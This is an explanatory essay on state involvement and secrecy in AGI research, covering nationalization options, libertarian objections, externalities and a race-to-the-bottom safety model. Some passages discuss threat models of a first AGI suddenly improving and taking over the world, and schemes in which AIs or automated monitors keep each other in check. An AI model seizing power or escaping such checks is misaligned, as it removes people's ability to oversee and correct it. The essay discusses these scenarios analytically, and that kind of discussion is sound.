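# Government and AGI research: the arguments for and against state involvement and secrecy

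## What are the choices, and how did the question arise?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as good as skilled people at nearly all cognitive work, from writing software to doing science. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses them at this work. Whoever builds either may gain great economic and military power, and may do great harm by accident, so governments have an interest in the research whether or not they take part in it. People disagree about how far the state should go in governing AGI research or doing it itself. They also disagree about which parts of the work developers should publish and which they may keep from rivals, the public or the government.

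Most AGI research happens in frontier labs, the companies and institutes that train the most capable AI models. The blogger jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, counts three or four private organizations able to produce state-of-the-art models and compares them with heavy industry because they control land, buildings, grid capacity, gas turbines and computing power. Their product is much easier to move than these assets. Training adjusts a vast set of numbers inside a model until its answers improve. The labs spend their money to produce these numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download (open weights), while others keep them on guarded servers and sell access.

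### A ladder of state involvement

State involvement means any use of government money, law or authority to shape AGI research. The ten options here run from the least state involvement to the most. Under the first, the state does almost nothing new. Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer, calls this "permissionless innovation". Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* describes it as an approach in which government would enforce existing laws and help industry set voluntary standards.

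1. Funding. The state pays and others do the research. In 2007 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency ran a prize contest for cars that could drive themselves through city traffic.
2. Disclosure rules. Developers must tell the government what they are doing. President Biden's 2023 executive order made developers of powerful models share safety-test results and details of large computing clusters, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, partly to narrow the gap between what frontier companies know and what governments know, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains.
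3. Testing before release. Government experts examine a model before the public gets it. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day pathway for this.
4. Licensing. Nobody may train or release certain models without permission. The US Food and Drug Administration has this power over new drugs. The June 2026 order gave no agency such a power over AI.
5. Security mandates. The state sets rules for guarding weights, buildings and staff. American defense contractors already have to protect sensitive data to a federal standard and report breaches.
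6. Priority orders. The state makes a firm serve public needs first. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 allows this, and officials used it to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic.
7. Equity stakes. The state takes shares. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, reported that the US government already held stakes in Intel and IBM, and that no legal mechanism existed for the stakes in AI companies that Trump wanted. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, reportedly suggested 5 percent of each leading company, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*.
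8. Ownership. The state holds a controlling share or the whole firm, as the US Treasury did with General Motors after its 2009 bankruptcy.
9. A sole state project. One government program takes the place of the competing ones, on the pattern of the wartime Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

The choices are only roughly in order of state control. A licensing agency can stop a dangerous release without owning any of the lab, which a shareholder with 5 percent cannot do. A state might also own a lab outright and not interfere with its scientists. So for any proposal, it is more useful to ask who decides about training, release and access than who holds the shares.

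### Hard and soft nationalization

On the top two rungs, the government owns a lab or operates it directly, which is called hard nationalization. Soft nationalization means growing government control, through some mixture of the lower rungs, over labs that stay privately owned. The term fits only when the controls accumulate until officials settle matters that owners normally settle, such as who may buy a model or which projects the staff work on. Inspections and licenses alone are not enough, since banks, airlines and drug makers all have them and nobody calls those industries nationalized.

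A single government takeover of the frontier labs looks unlikely in the United States, mostly for practical reasons. Some of the labs sit inside companies worth more than $1 trillion that have built their other products around the same models, so the state could not take over the lab without damaging the rest of the company. Shareholders would fight it. The Cairo Review also points to unsettled questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law. American officials tend to credit private competition for their country's lead in AI, and merging the labs would end that competition and the variety of approaches it supports. The strongest reason is that a government can get most of what it wants with milder measures. It can impose a security mandate if it fears that China will steal model weights, and it can sign a contract or issue a priority order if the armed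 forces need access.

The likelier course is a climb in stages. The Cairo Review expects reports and tests first, then government permission for some training runs and releases, then classified development work and state priority in the use of chips and power. Hard nationalization would become a serious option only if all this failed, or after a crisis. Four things could speed the climb:

- a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold;
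- a leap in capability that officials hear about too late;
- armed forces that come to depend on the models;
- a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

The early steps may not need a new law. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a forum post from March 2025, describes a scenario in which a couple of officials visit each lab and ask unofficially to follow its progress, backed by the threat of using existing export and security law. Something close to this had happened by mid-2026, when several AI executives reportedly believed that the government expected early access to their new models, regardless of the written rules.

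All this concerns the United States. China's government has far more leverage over private firms, so it has less need to seize them. It can steer them through model registration, procurement, the allocation of computing power and party channels. An outright takeover might also drive away the engineers who make the labs valuable.

### Two kinds of secrecy

Know-how secrecy means withholding methods, code or model weights from rivals and possible misusers. Capability secrecy means withholding from the public or from overseers what a system can do, how its owners use it and what risks it poses. A lab can practice one without the other. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, kept its Mythos model from general release and gave it only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. But it told the public that it did this because Mythos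 outperforms people at some of the tasks involved in attacking computer systems. A developer could also do the reverse, posting its weights online while withholding the results of its own safety tests.

An argument for keeping model weights secret is rarely an argument for keeping a model's abilities secret. The risk of theft justifies guarding the weights, but it is a poor reason to hide a dangerous ability from a regulator, who can learn of the ability without holding the weights. LawAI considers voluntary company reports insufficient and wants mandatory incident reporting and more visibility into the systems that companies deploy only internally.

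Who imposes the secrecy also matters. Anthropic chose to hold Mythos back. But classification, which legally limits information to people the government has cleared, applies even to a lab that wants to publish, and violating it can be a crime. The American testing arrangement of 2026 combines company choice with state secrecy. A lab volunteers its model and the government runs classified tests on it, so officials may know things about the model that its users do not.

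Both state and private research can be open or secret. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, published the weights of its Falcon models in 2023, while Los Alamos, the American government's atomic bomb laboratory, kept nearly all its work secret. Among private developers, the OpenCog project publishes the code of its AGI system, while Anthropic restricted Mythos to chosen partners. Supporters and opponents of state involvement therefore still have to decide whether weights should be public and whether a state project should be classified.

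### From relinquishment to nationalization

The debate began when Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in Wired (2000) that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and intelligent robots posed a new danger because their products could copy themselves. Joy called for relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", and cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. Joy also saw that relinquishment would be hard to verify, a problem that has remained part of the debate. Governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, but companies were developing the new technologies, so anyone checking compliance would have to look inside firms that wanted to protect their trade secrets.

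Replies came within months. The transhumanist philosopher Max More called relinquishment unrealistic in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). The inventor Ray Kurzweil thought the technologies were inevitable, and in *Promise and Peril* (2000) he called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead of relinquishment.

The sociologist James Hughes shared Joy's fear but rejected his remedy. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (2007), he argued that states had never managed to completely ban a technology with large civilian benefits. He thought they should instead regulate across borders, through agencies able to inspect laboratories and trigger sanctions or, at the extreme, military force. He also wanted states to fund defensive research, since private investors see little profit in preventing a hypothetical catastrophe. Hughes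 did not name the two kinds of secrecy, but he treated them differently. He thought authorities should review some dangerous research before publication and cut parts of it. But he expected the main threats to come from "secretive military research programs" and from groups hidden in closed regimes, and he thought open societies would find it easier to spot trouble.

In *Accelerating AI*, the law professor McGinnis (2010) rejected both heavy regulation and relinquishment. He reasoned that competing states would not give up a military advantage and that nobody could verify a ban on work that people could do in a garage. He proposed that the United States instead offer modest grants for "friendly AI", meaning AI that will not use its autonomy to endanger people. Panels of scientists would choose the projects, as they do for the National Institutes of Health, because the government knew too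 little to write detailed requirements or even to define the goal of a prize. In a footnote, he observed that the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organization, seemed to want the government not to intervene.

The point about the garage is much weaker now, as is Hughes's similar point that the idea of a "facility" had no relevance to AI research. Training a frontier model now takes the land, turbines and grid capacity that jhallard describes, and inspectors can find those. The objection still applies to stolen or published weights, which people can run with far less equipment than it took to train them.

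Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, thought regulators were too slow and relinquishment was unenforceable. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) proposed building an AI somewhat smarter than people and connecting it to worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots so that it could block dangerous technologies. It would hand over power within 200 years, by which time people might have learned how to create superintelligence safely. He compared the nanny to government, which he considered offensive but necessary because of human nature. He accepted that installing it would require either one party to act without everyone's permission or the most powerful states to cooperate much more closely.

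The plan was attractive because a nanny seemed much easier to build than a superintelligence with reliably good goals. According to the wiki entry *nanny ai*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disagreed, suggesting that a safe nanny would require solving most of the same problems. If they were right, the plan would buy little time. Although Goertzel supported this much central control, he did not favor secrecy. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) looked for ways to make openly published AGI safer without restricting its development.

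These writers were mostly arguing about machines that nobody yet knew how to build. By 2024 private labs had models of obvious economic and military value, and the proposals became more concrete. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast that the US government would gather the work into one national project, and a commission that advises Congress recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project.

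In 2026 the question entered open politics. Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), complained that every technological revolution brings the same call for central management. The journalist Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likened AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argued against leaving it with oligarchs. The columnist Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, took a position between them and wanted the state to be the referee, not the main player. According to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, Anthropic was meanwhile in court with the Department of Defense, which had designated the company a supply chain risk, and a federal court in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction.

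## Why do libertarians want the state kept out of AGI research?

Libertarians hold that people should be free to use their own labor and property as they like unless they use force or fraud against others. Because governments enforce their laws by force, libertarians want a strong reason before accepting any law. Minimal-state libertarians accept police, courts and an army, so they would let a court punish a lab whose model injured someone. Anarchist libertarians would leave even these services to private firms and voluntary agreements. An AGI lab would then answer only to its customers, its insurers and any private arbitrators it had agreed to obey.

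Many people who use libertarian arguments about AI accept more government than this. Adam Thierer, who set out the case at length for the R Street Institute in June 2026, accepts broad-based taxes and regulations that apply to everyone. He objects to government ownership, equity stakes and "partnerships" in which AI companies share their profits with the state. Senator Bernie Sanders had just proposed that the government own half of each large AI company, and the press had reported talks between Trump officials and the labs about partnerships. Thierer thinks these plans all rest on the mistaken premise that AI is too important to leave to competing firms.

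He predicts they would slow innovation, reward firms with political connections, weaken the United States against its rivals and endanger free speech. The predictions about innovation and rivalry are objections only if faster progress in AI is good. Someone who expects AGI to be hard to control may see a slower pace as a benefit.

Thierer also treats state ownership and regulation together, writing that nationalization would bring licensing, review procedures and compliance mandates. But a state can do either without the other, so a good argument against ownership doesn't settle whether labs should need permission to train or release a model.

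### Nobody at the center knows enough

The economist Friedrich Hayek supplied the best-known argument against central planning. Applied to AGI research, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Good decisions about what to build, and how, depend on knowledge scattered among many people.
2. Much of this knowledge concerns particular times and places. It changes daily and does not fit into the statistics that a central office receives.
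3. A planner has to decide without it, while competing firms can each act on the part they have.
4. So the decisions should stay with competing firms.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) answered economists who thought that a well-informed planning board could run an economy. He used the example of tin to show how a market manages without one. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises, and tens of thousands of users economize on tin. Hardly any of them know what happened, and they don't need to, because the higher price is reason enough to use less.

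Thierer makes a similar case for permissionless innovation, which he credits with the success of the American internet industry. He also points out that some of today's leading AI firms were unknown to the public a few years ago, so an official choosing which companies to support would probably have missed them.

Hayek himself applied the argument mainly to practical knowledge, such as which machine is standing idle. He conceded that a body of well-chosen experts might be best placed to command scientific knowledge, although somebody would still have to choose the experts. Much of what an AGI lab needs to know is scientific, so the argument applies less strongly to AGI research.

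The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) extended the argument to science in *The Republic of Science*. He compared scientists to people putting together a giant jigsaw puzzle, who work fastest when they can all see the puzzle and each adds a piece as soon as it fits. If one person gave all the orders, the group would achieve no more than that person could alone. Scientists coordinate by reading each other's published results, and Polanyi thought central direction would bring their progress almost to a standstill.

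Polanyi's puzzle argument fits AGI research better than the tin example does, but it is not an argument against the state in particular. It depends on researchers seeing each other's work, so it also counts against frontier labs that hide their methods from each other. Polanyi did not think it mattered whether the money was public or private, as long as scientists' own judgment of merit guided it. His argument counts against a single state project with a single plan, but not against government grants awarded by panels of scientists, which McGinnis proposed.

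AI itself may undermine Hayek's second premise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, modeled a headquarters with two local managers, such as a café chain and the people who run its cafés. If the managers' local knowledge cannot leave their heads, the business creates more value when they own the cafés, because owners have more reason to invest effort. This is Hayek's result. But if AI can record the knowledge and send it to headquarters, central ownership creates more value whenever

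λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α is the share of that value the manager could produce alone. If α is 0.2, central ownership wins once coordination raises the value of effort by more than 60 percent. (It may win below that point too, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.)

A second version of the model limits how many sites headquarters can keep track of. With N managers and capacity for K sites, the condition becomes

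λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

If ten cafés have the same α of 0.2 and headquarters can follow only five of them, λ must exceed about 2.5. If AI lets headquarters follow all ten, the threshold falls to about 1.24.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this in retailing. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores by satellite from 1987, and its central managers came to decide what each store stocked.

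Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* replies that this misses half of Hayek's point. Competition creates knowledge as well as transmitting it, because nobody knows whether a product will succeed until someone risks money on it. Sony's market research repeatedly found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979. No planner could have collected data on this demand beforehand, because people did not want the Walkman until it existed.

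The reply is more persuasive for AGI research than for cookies. A lab learns whether a new training method works by paying to try it, and labs with different hunches try different methods. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that local decisions may keep an advantage during turbulence and innovation. The Cosmos Institute is less convincing when it argues that no machine could match a bank manager who senses that a borrower is in trouble. Polanyi made a similar claim about drivers' skill, but cars can now drive themselves.

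Even if AI favors central control, the controller may be a company. Acemoglu (2023) asked why anyone should expect markets to keep information decentralized when Alphabet and Microsoft were leading the technology. This is awkward for libertarians because Hayek described monopoly as a halfway house between competition and central planning, and with only three or four organizations at the frontier, AGI research may already be close to monopoly.

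A more basic objection is that prices reflect a harm only when the buyer or seller bears it. Buyers of tin feel a tin shortage, but if a model helps a stranger build a weapon, most of the victims won't be the lab's customers. A market therefore shows what sells, but it shows what is safe only where buyers can see the danger and would suffer from it themselves.

Air travel illustrates the difference between harm to customers and harm to bystanders. Moses and Savage estimate in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety* that the temporary loss of demand after a crash is about 15 percent of a month's revenue, or some $40 million for an average jet airline. That gives airlines a reason to be careful. But a crash also harms people who live under the flight path, and those who aren't customers can't respond by taking their business elsewhere.

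### Regulators come to serve the firms they regulate

Airlines are also the standard example of regulatory capture. The argument comes from public choice theory, which assumes that officials, like other people, respond to their own interests, including their budgets, their careers and avoiding public failures. The firms they regulate care a lot about each decision and employ people to influence it, while most of the public never hears of it. So regulation gradually comes to protect existing firms. If AGI follows this pattern, an agency set up to control today's leading labs will end up protecting them from new competitors.

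The economist Alfred Kahn described the mechanism in *The Economics of Regulation* (1971), which Thierer quotes at length. Kahn wrote that a commission responsible for an industry's performance has to keep its companies healthy, and gradually comes to identify their interest with the public's. President Carter later put Kahn in charge of the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), which decided where American airlines could fly and what they could charge.

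*How Airline Markets Work...Or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2013) describes how the US airline industry sought protective regulation, which Congress provided in 1938. The 16 existing national carriers automatically kept their routes. The Civil Aeronautics Board had a duty to prevent "destructive" competition and interpreted it so strictly that no new national carrier entered the market in the next four decades, although traffic grew by around 14 to 16 percent a year. An airline that wanted to fly a competitor's route had to show that the competitor would not suffer. By 1958, 23 of the 100 busiest routes were effectively monopolies and another 57 effectively had two carriers.

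Passengers paid higher fares as a result. The board had no power over flights within a single state, so economists could compare fares on those flights with fares on the routes it regulated. In 1965 the cheapest ticket from Boston to Washington cost $24.65. An airline flying only within California charged $11.43 between Los Angeles and San Francisco, a route 59 miles shorter. Another study found that regulated fares in 1968 were between 20 and nearly 100 percent above the long-run cost of competitive service.

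Capture produced a great deal of waste but surprisingly little profit for the airlines. Since they could not compete on price, they competed by flying more often, and by the early 1970s their planes were less than half full on average. When the board raised fares to improve profits, the airlines added more flights and their costs rose again. Kahn concluded that only abolishing the board would work, and in 1978 Congress passed a law that ended its control of fares and routes and provided for its closure.

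This is good evidence against a regulator that decides how many firms an industry needs, but much weaker evidence against safety rules. Congress removed the economic controls but never deregulated aircraft safety, which was the job of a separate body, now the Federal Aviation Administration. Borenstein and Rose found little evidence that economic and safety regulation affected each other much.

The two would be harder to separate in AI. A safety test that costs tens of millions of dollars also keeps out any newcomer who cannot afford it, whatever the regulator intends. A sensible lesson from the CAB is that an AI regulator should have no duty to keep the labs profitable and no power to ask whether the market needs another one. A strict public choice theorist would not have predicted that Kahn, a regulator, would help to dismantle his own agency with the support of politicians who could have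 gone on using it.

Ownership gives politicians more direct influence. Thierer reports that the Trump administration acquired stakes or "golden shares" (which carry special voting rights) in a dozen companies within about a year. The administration used its golden share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Thierer also cites findings by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, that politicians interfere in state-owned firms and use them for patronage.

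Formally limiting the state's role would not stop companies from seeking favors. OpenAI reportedly hoped that its offer of a 5 percent stake, worth about $42.6 billion, would ease political pressure. In his Techdirt article *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), Mike Masnick saw the offer as a payment to avoid attack. He also complained that venture capitalists who had denounced the Biden administration's mild and mostly voluntary AI policies said nothing against Trump's plan to take equity. If Masnick is right, some of the opposition to regulation came from investors who cared more about gaining access to power than about limiting it.

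### Control of AI is control of speech

People increasingly use AI models to look things up and to write, so whoever decides what the models may say can influence what people read and how they express themselves. Governments have often used control over broadcasters and other media to punish critics. Libertarians conclude that if governments gain control over the models, they will do the same with a much more powerful tool.

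Thierer's main example is broadcasting, where American stations need a federal license and must serve "the public interest". He says Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, threatened to revoke licenses because he disliked coverage of the Iran war and jokes about Trump on late-night television. Thierer expects officials with a stake in an AI company to put similar pressure on its content policies. He also quotes Greg Lukianoff, who runs a free-speech organization and fears that a government monopoly on advanced AI could distort the production of knowledge.

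David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the same warning to conservatives in a post (Nusca, 2026, *David Sacks has concerns about government equity in AI companies*). Many conservatives already oppose a central bank digital currency, government-issued electronic money that they fear would let officials watch or block payments. Sacks said they should worry even more about "Central Government AI", which would have "more totalistic power" over information and behavior. He thought nationalization would speed up a fusion of corporations and government that had already begun.

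According to NewsX, Sacks could see why Sanders's proposal appealed to the public. He blamed the heads of the AI labs for frightening people with predictions of mass unemployment, which he did not believe, and joked that he could almost support the proposal as a "stupidity tax" on the companies. Nusca writes that on the same day, Trump spoke favorably of a partnership that might pay dividends to the public.

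The speech argument is stronger against some policies than others. Sanders's bill would give one owner half of every large AI company, which comes close to the monopoly that Lukianoff describes. A state that publishes its own model and leaves the others alone, as Abu Dhabi did with Falcon, has no such power. The broadcasting example is about vague licensing standards, since Carr's commission does not own the stations it threatened. An agency has much less power to threaten people if it may refuse a license only when a model fails a published test, such as one for helping to make nerve gas, than if it may judge the public interest.

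Private owners also decide what their models will discuss, and the First Amendment does not limit them because it restrains only the government. Thierer argues that competition among many models protects people, because a user who dislikes one company's policies can switch to another. This protection depends on the alternatives being about as good, and it weakens if a few labs pull far ahead and adopt similar policies, perhaps because the same politicians have pressured all of them.

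### A state with AGI would need fewer willing people

The last argument is about force:

1. The state already controls the police, the prisons and the army.
2. Its rulers still depend on large numbers of people to carry out orders, and those people can refuse, leak or desert.
3. AGI could do much of the work of soldiers, censors and clerks, and its owners could build it to obey.
4. So a government with AGI could do things that its own staff would once have prevented, up to and including a coup.
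5. AGI should therefore stay out of the government's hands.

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann make a similar argument about markets in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017). They think civilization serves people's interests because people have skills or capital to offer in exchange. AGI would make human skills nearly worthless, and most people have little capital. They suggest giving everyone alive on a chosen day an equal share of the unclaimed resources of space, mostly held in trust and released gradually. This might preserve people's bargaining power with companies, but it would do less to protect them from a government, which could confiscate the shares if it no longer needed anyone's cooperation to do so.

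The same paper gives an example of an agency discarding limits on its own power. William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, started a surveillance system called ThinThread that kept personal data encrypted unless a judge found probable cause. The agency canceled it shortly before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and later replaced it with a similar system that lacked these protections.

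The second and third premises are plausible, but they also apply to private rulers. The head of a company depends on engineers who can resign or talk to the press, and AGI could replace them too. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect that centralized economic power can lead to centralized political power. A libertarian can answer that a company has no army and that courts can restrain it, but this requires a state strong enough to restrain a company that has AGI. Minimal-state libertarians therefore have a reason to want some public oversight of the labs, while anarchists have to rely on rival companies to restrain such a company.

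The conclusion also goes further than the premises support. If the state stays out of AGI research, its army and police can still buy the finished product. Limits on how governments may use AI, such as a rule that certain orders must go through a person, would preserve the check that soldiers and officials now provide. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* proposes a principle of this kind for democracies, that AI should empower individual people and not automate the decisions of a central authority. Such limits require more law about AI, though it would bind officials rather than researchers.

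### Many watchers instead of one controller

Libertarians who make the arguments about capture, speech and force predict that a state would misuse control over AGI. Peterson and colleagues go further, arguing that AGI is safer with many holders than with any single one, however well-meaning. They wrote for the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced technology, and presented the paper at a conference on catastrophic risk.

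They were responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who feared that the first AGI might improve very suddenly and take over the world. In that case everything would depend on giving it the right goals beforehand. Peterson and colleagues compare choosing those goals to searching for a perfect dictator. Philosophers have disagreed for thousands of years about what is good, and they are unlikely to agree before engineers build the first AGI.

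They propose to leave the question open. They argue that civilization is already a kind of superintelligence, made up of people, companies, states and machines with different aims. It has no single goal and works mostly through voluntary exchange, which tends, imperfectly, to make the participants better off without harming others. If designers can control the first AGI well enough to choose its goals, they should also be able to stop it from taking over. They could then spread its abilities among many systems that serve different owners and keep each other in check.

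This last step doesn't address whether designers would choose to do what they could. A lab with the first AGI might be able to share it but prefer to keep it, and somebody would then have to force the lab to share it. The three writers also don't think that events will make sharing easy. They agree with Bostrom that a sudden takeoff is both more likely and more dangerous than a gradual one, and a sudden takeoff gives the other systems little time to catch up.

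Their model for the arrangement is the US Constitution. James Madison and the other framers had to design an institution more powerful than any person, out of people they did not trust. They divided its powers so that each part would obstruct the others. This made government slower and less efficient, which Peterson and colleagues consider worth accepting to avoid tyranny. They want designers of AGI likewise to try to avoid the worst outcomes rather than seek the best one.

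The comparison is helpful, but it supports a minimal-state view, in which government is divided and limited, rather than keeping the state out. The branches of the American government check each other through courts and laws that all of them recognize. Rival AGI labs have no such framework unless a government supplies one or they manage to agree on one themselves.

Another part of the paper comes nearer to anarchism. Peterson and colleagues imagine defending against weapons made with atomic precision through a network of automatic monitors that watch each other as well as everyone else. The network would enforce "rules of voluntarism" and act physically against any monitor that malfunctioned. No government would run it, but they acknowledge that it would hold an effective monopoly of force, which anarchists want to abolish. The network would also have to start everywhere at once. If one country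 was ready early, it might attack first for fear that another would, and Peterson and colleagues see no simple answer to this.

The scheme depends on secure computers, since AIs cannot hold each other to rules if they can break into the systems that enforce them. The paper acknowledges a market failure here. Programmers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, but companies rarely use them. A small firm can ignore security because attackers prefer bigger targets, and once it has grown, it can afford to manage the damage. A security mechanism that raises the cost of running software by even 3 percent is unlikely to spread widely.

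The paper predicted in 2017 that software able to find unknown flaws would probably arrive before AGI and that existing systems would not survive it. Anthropic's reasons for restricting Mythos suggest that the first prediction was right. Customers and competitors have not produced the security that decentralized safety needs, so its supporters have to explain who will pay for that security. The government could, and Peterson and colleagues themselves welcomed US Department of Defense funding for seL4, an operating-system core with a mathematical proof of its security.

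They also pointed to OpenAI as promising, because its founders had pledged $1 billion to develop AI and distribute it widely. Sam Altman had said that many AIs would work together to stop the occasional bad actor. By March 2026, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, and it had become one of the few companies that decentralists worry about.

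## What objections does unregulated development face?

The market gives the owners of AGI little reason to prevent harm to people who are not their customers. This is an objection to the libertarian view that competing owners would develop AGI better than government officials would.

### A developer pays for only part of the damage

The developer of a dangerous model keeps the profit from it but pays for a catastrophe only if a court orders it to, and a court cannot collect more than the developer owns. Economists call this kind of harm, which falls on people outside a transaction, an externality.

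Suppose a release would earn a company G and has a probability p of causing a catastrophe that costs H. The company has assets A. Even if the law makes it pay for all the harm it does, the release is profitable whenever

G > p × min(H, A)

where min(H, A) is the smaller of the two. If everyone's losses counted, the gain would have to exceed p × H.

If a company worth $850 billion, roughly OpenAI's valuation in March 2026, runs a 1 percent risk of causing a $10 trillion disaster, the expected damage is $100 billion. The company can pay no more than it is worth, so its expected payment is only $8.5 billion. A release that earned it $20 billion would therefore be worth the risk to the company, despite much larger expected losses for everyone else. The company would also have no financial reason to stop a $1 trillion disaster from growing to $10 trillion, because it would be bankrupt either way.

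In practice it would pay even less. A valuation is what investors think future profits are worth, and a catastrophe would wipe out most of it. Shareholders also have limited liability, so they can't lose more than they invested.

AI research has external benefits as well as external harms. A lab whose model helps find a cure earns only part of what the cure is worth to patients, so a rule that slows all AI research may prevent more good than harm. The externality argument therefore supports rules for releases that could do enormous harm, but not rules that slow the whole industry.

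A libertarian can also reply that the people who run the labs would suffer in a global catastrophe like everyone else. This gives them an incentive to be careful, but it may not be enough when several labs are racing.

### Rivals cut precautions even when a disaster would ruin them too

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of such a race. It works as follows:

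1. There are n teams. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, so precautions slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds.

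The number e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, ability decides the race and skipping precautions gains little. At μ = 1, the weakest possible team could match the strongest by taking no precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

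Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s − s(1 − e), which equals se, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, which costs it ε/n. At the equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne)

In this model, each team chooses a safety level s, where 1 is complete safety. The teams choose complete safety if μ/(ne) is above 1, where n is the number of teams, μ is the importance of capability relative to safety in winning the race, and e is the enmity between teams. When μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose s = 1/2 and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, each chooses s = 1/5 and the risk rises to 80 percent.

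The result changes if every team knows every other team's capability. If the leader has safety s and a capability lead of Δ, the runner-up can overtake only by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can set its safety as high as Δ/e (up to a maximum of 1) without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With two teams and μ = e = 1, the average lead is 1/3, so the leader's average safety is also 1/3 and the risk is about 67 percent.

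The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues also cover teams that know only their own capability. With μ = 1 they give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own (the third column of the table), which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A lab cannot create that condition through secrecy, because it would still know its own capability. Hiding its capability from rivals makes no difference to the risk when enmity is high and raises it when enmity is low. Secrecy does lower the risk when capability matters more. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 4, the risk is 23 percent if everyone knows every team's capability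 and 8 percent if each team knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can undermine the trust that teams need to reach an agreement.

Such an agreement would greatly benefit the teams themselves. With two teams and μ = e = 1, each expects a payoff of 1/4 at the equilibrium, but would expect 1/2 if both promised complete safety and kept the promise. A libertarian could propose that the labs sign a contract, but the labs would need a way to check on each other and a court to enforce the deal, and antitrust law may prevent competitors from agreeing to slow down.

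The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody can measure μ or e for real labs. The model also leaves out much, including possibilities that Armstrong and colleagues mention: enmity could differ between teams, teams could be unsure of their own safety, and the race could unfold over time. It assumes a single race with one winner, so nobody learns from near misses. It also assumes that safety only slows teams down and never improves the product. On the discussion page *AI arms race*, a reader objected that real developers need some safety for their systems to work at all, and another suggestion was to add a government regulator.

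The model also leaves out losses to outsiders, and including them makes the result worse. In the model, a disaster is the worst possible outcome for the teams. Suppose instead that each team bears only half of the loss, so its payoff from a disaster is 0.5. The arithmetic is then the same as in the original model with twice the enmity. Two teams with μ = 1 and e = 0.5 would have taken complete precautions in the original model, but now they run a 50 percent risk.

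The model is fair evidence that good intentions and a stake in survival may not keep a race safe, but much weaker evidence that more competitors always mean more danger. In the model, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, adding teams lowers the risk because a weak team is less likely to win.

### One careless or malicious actor may be enough

Some dangers of unregulated development would exist even without a race. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and people do not know how to uninvent a technology.

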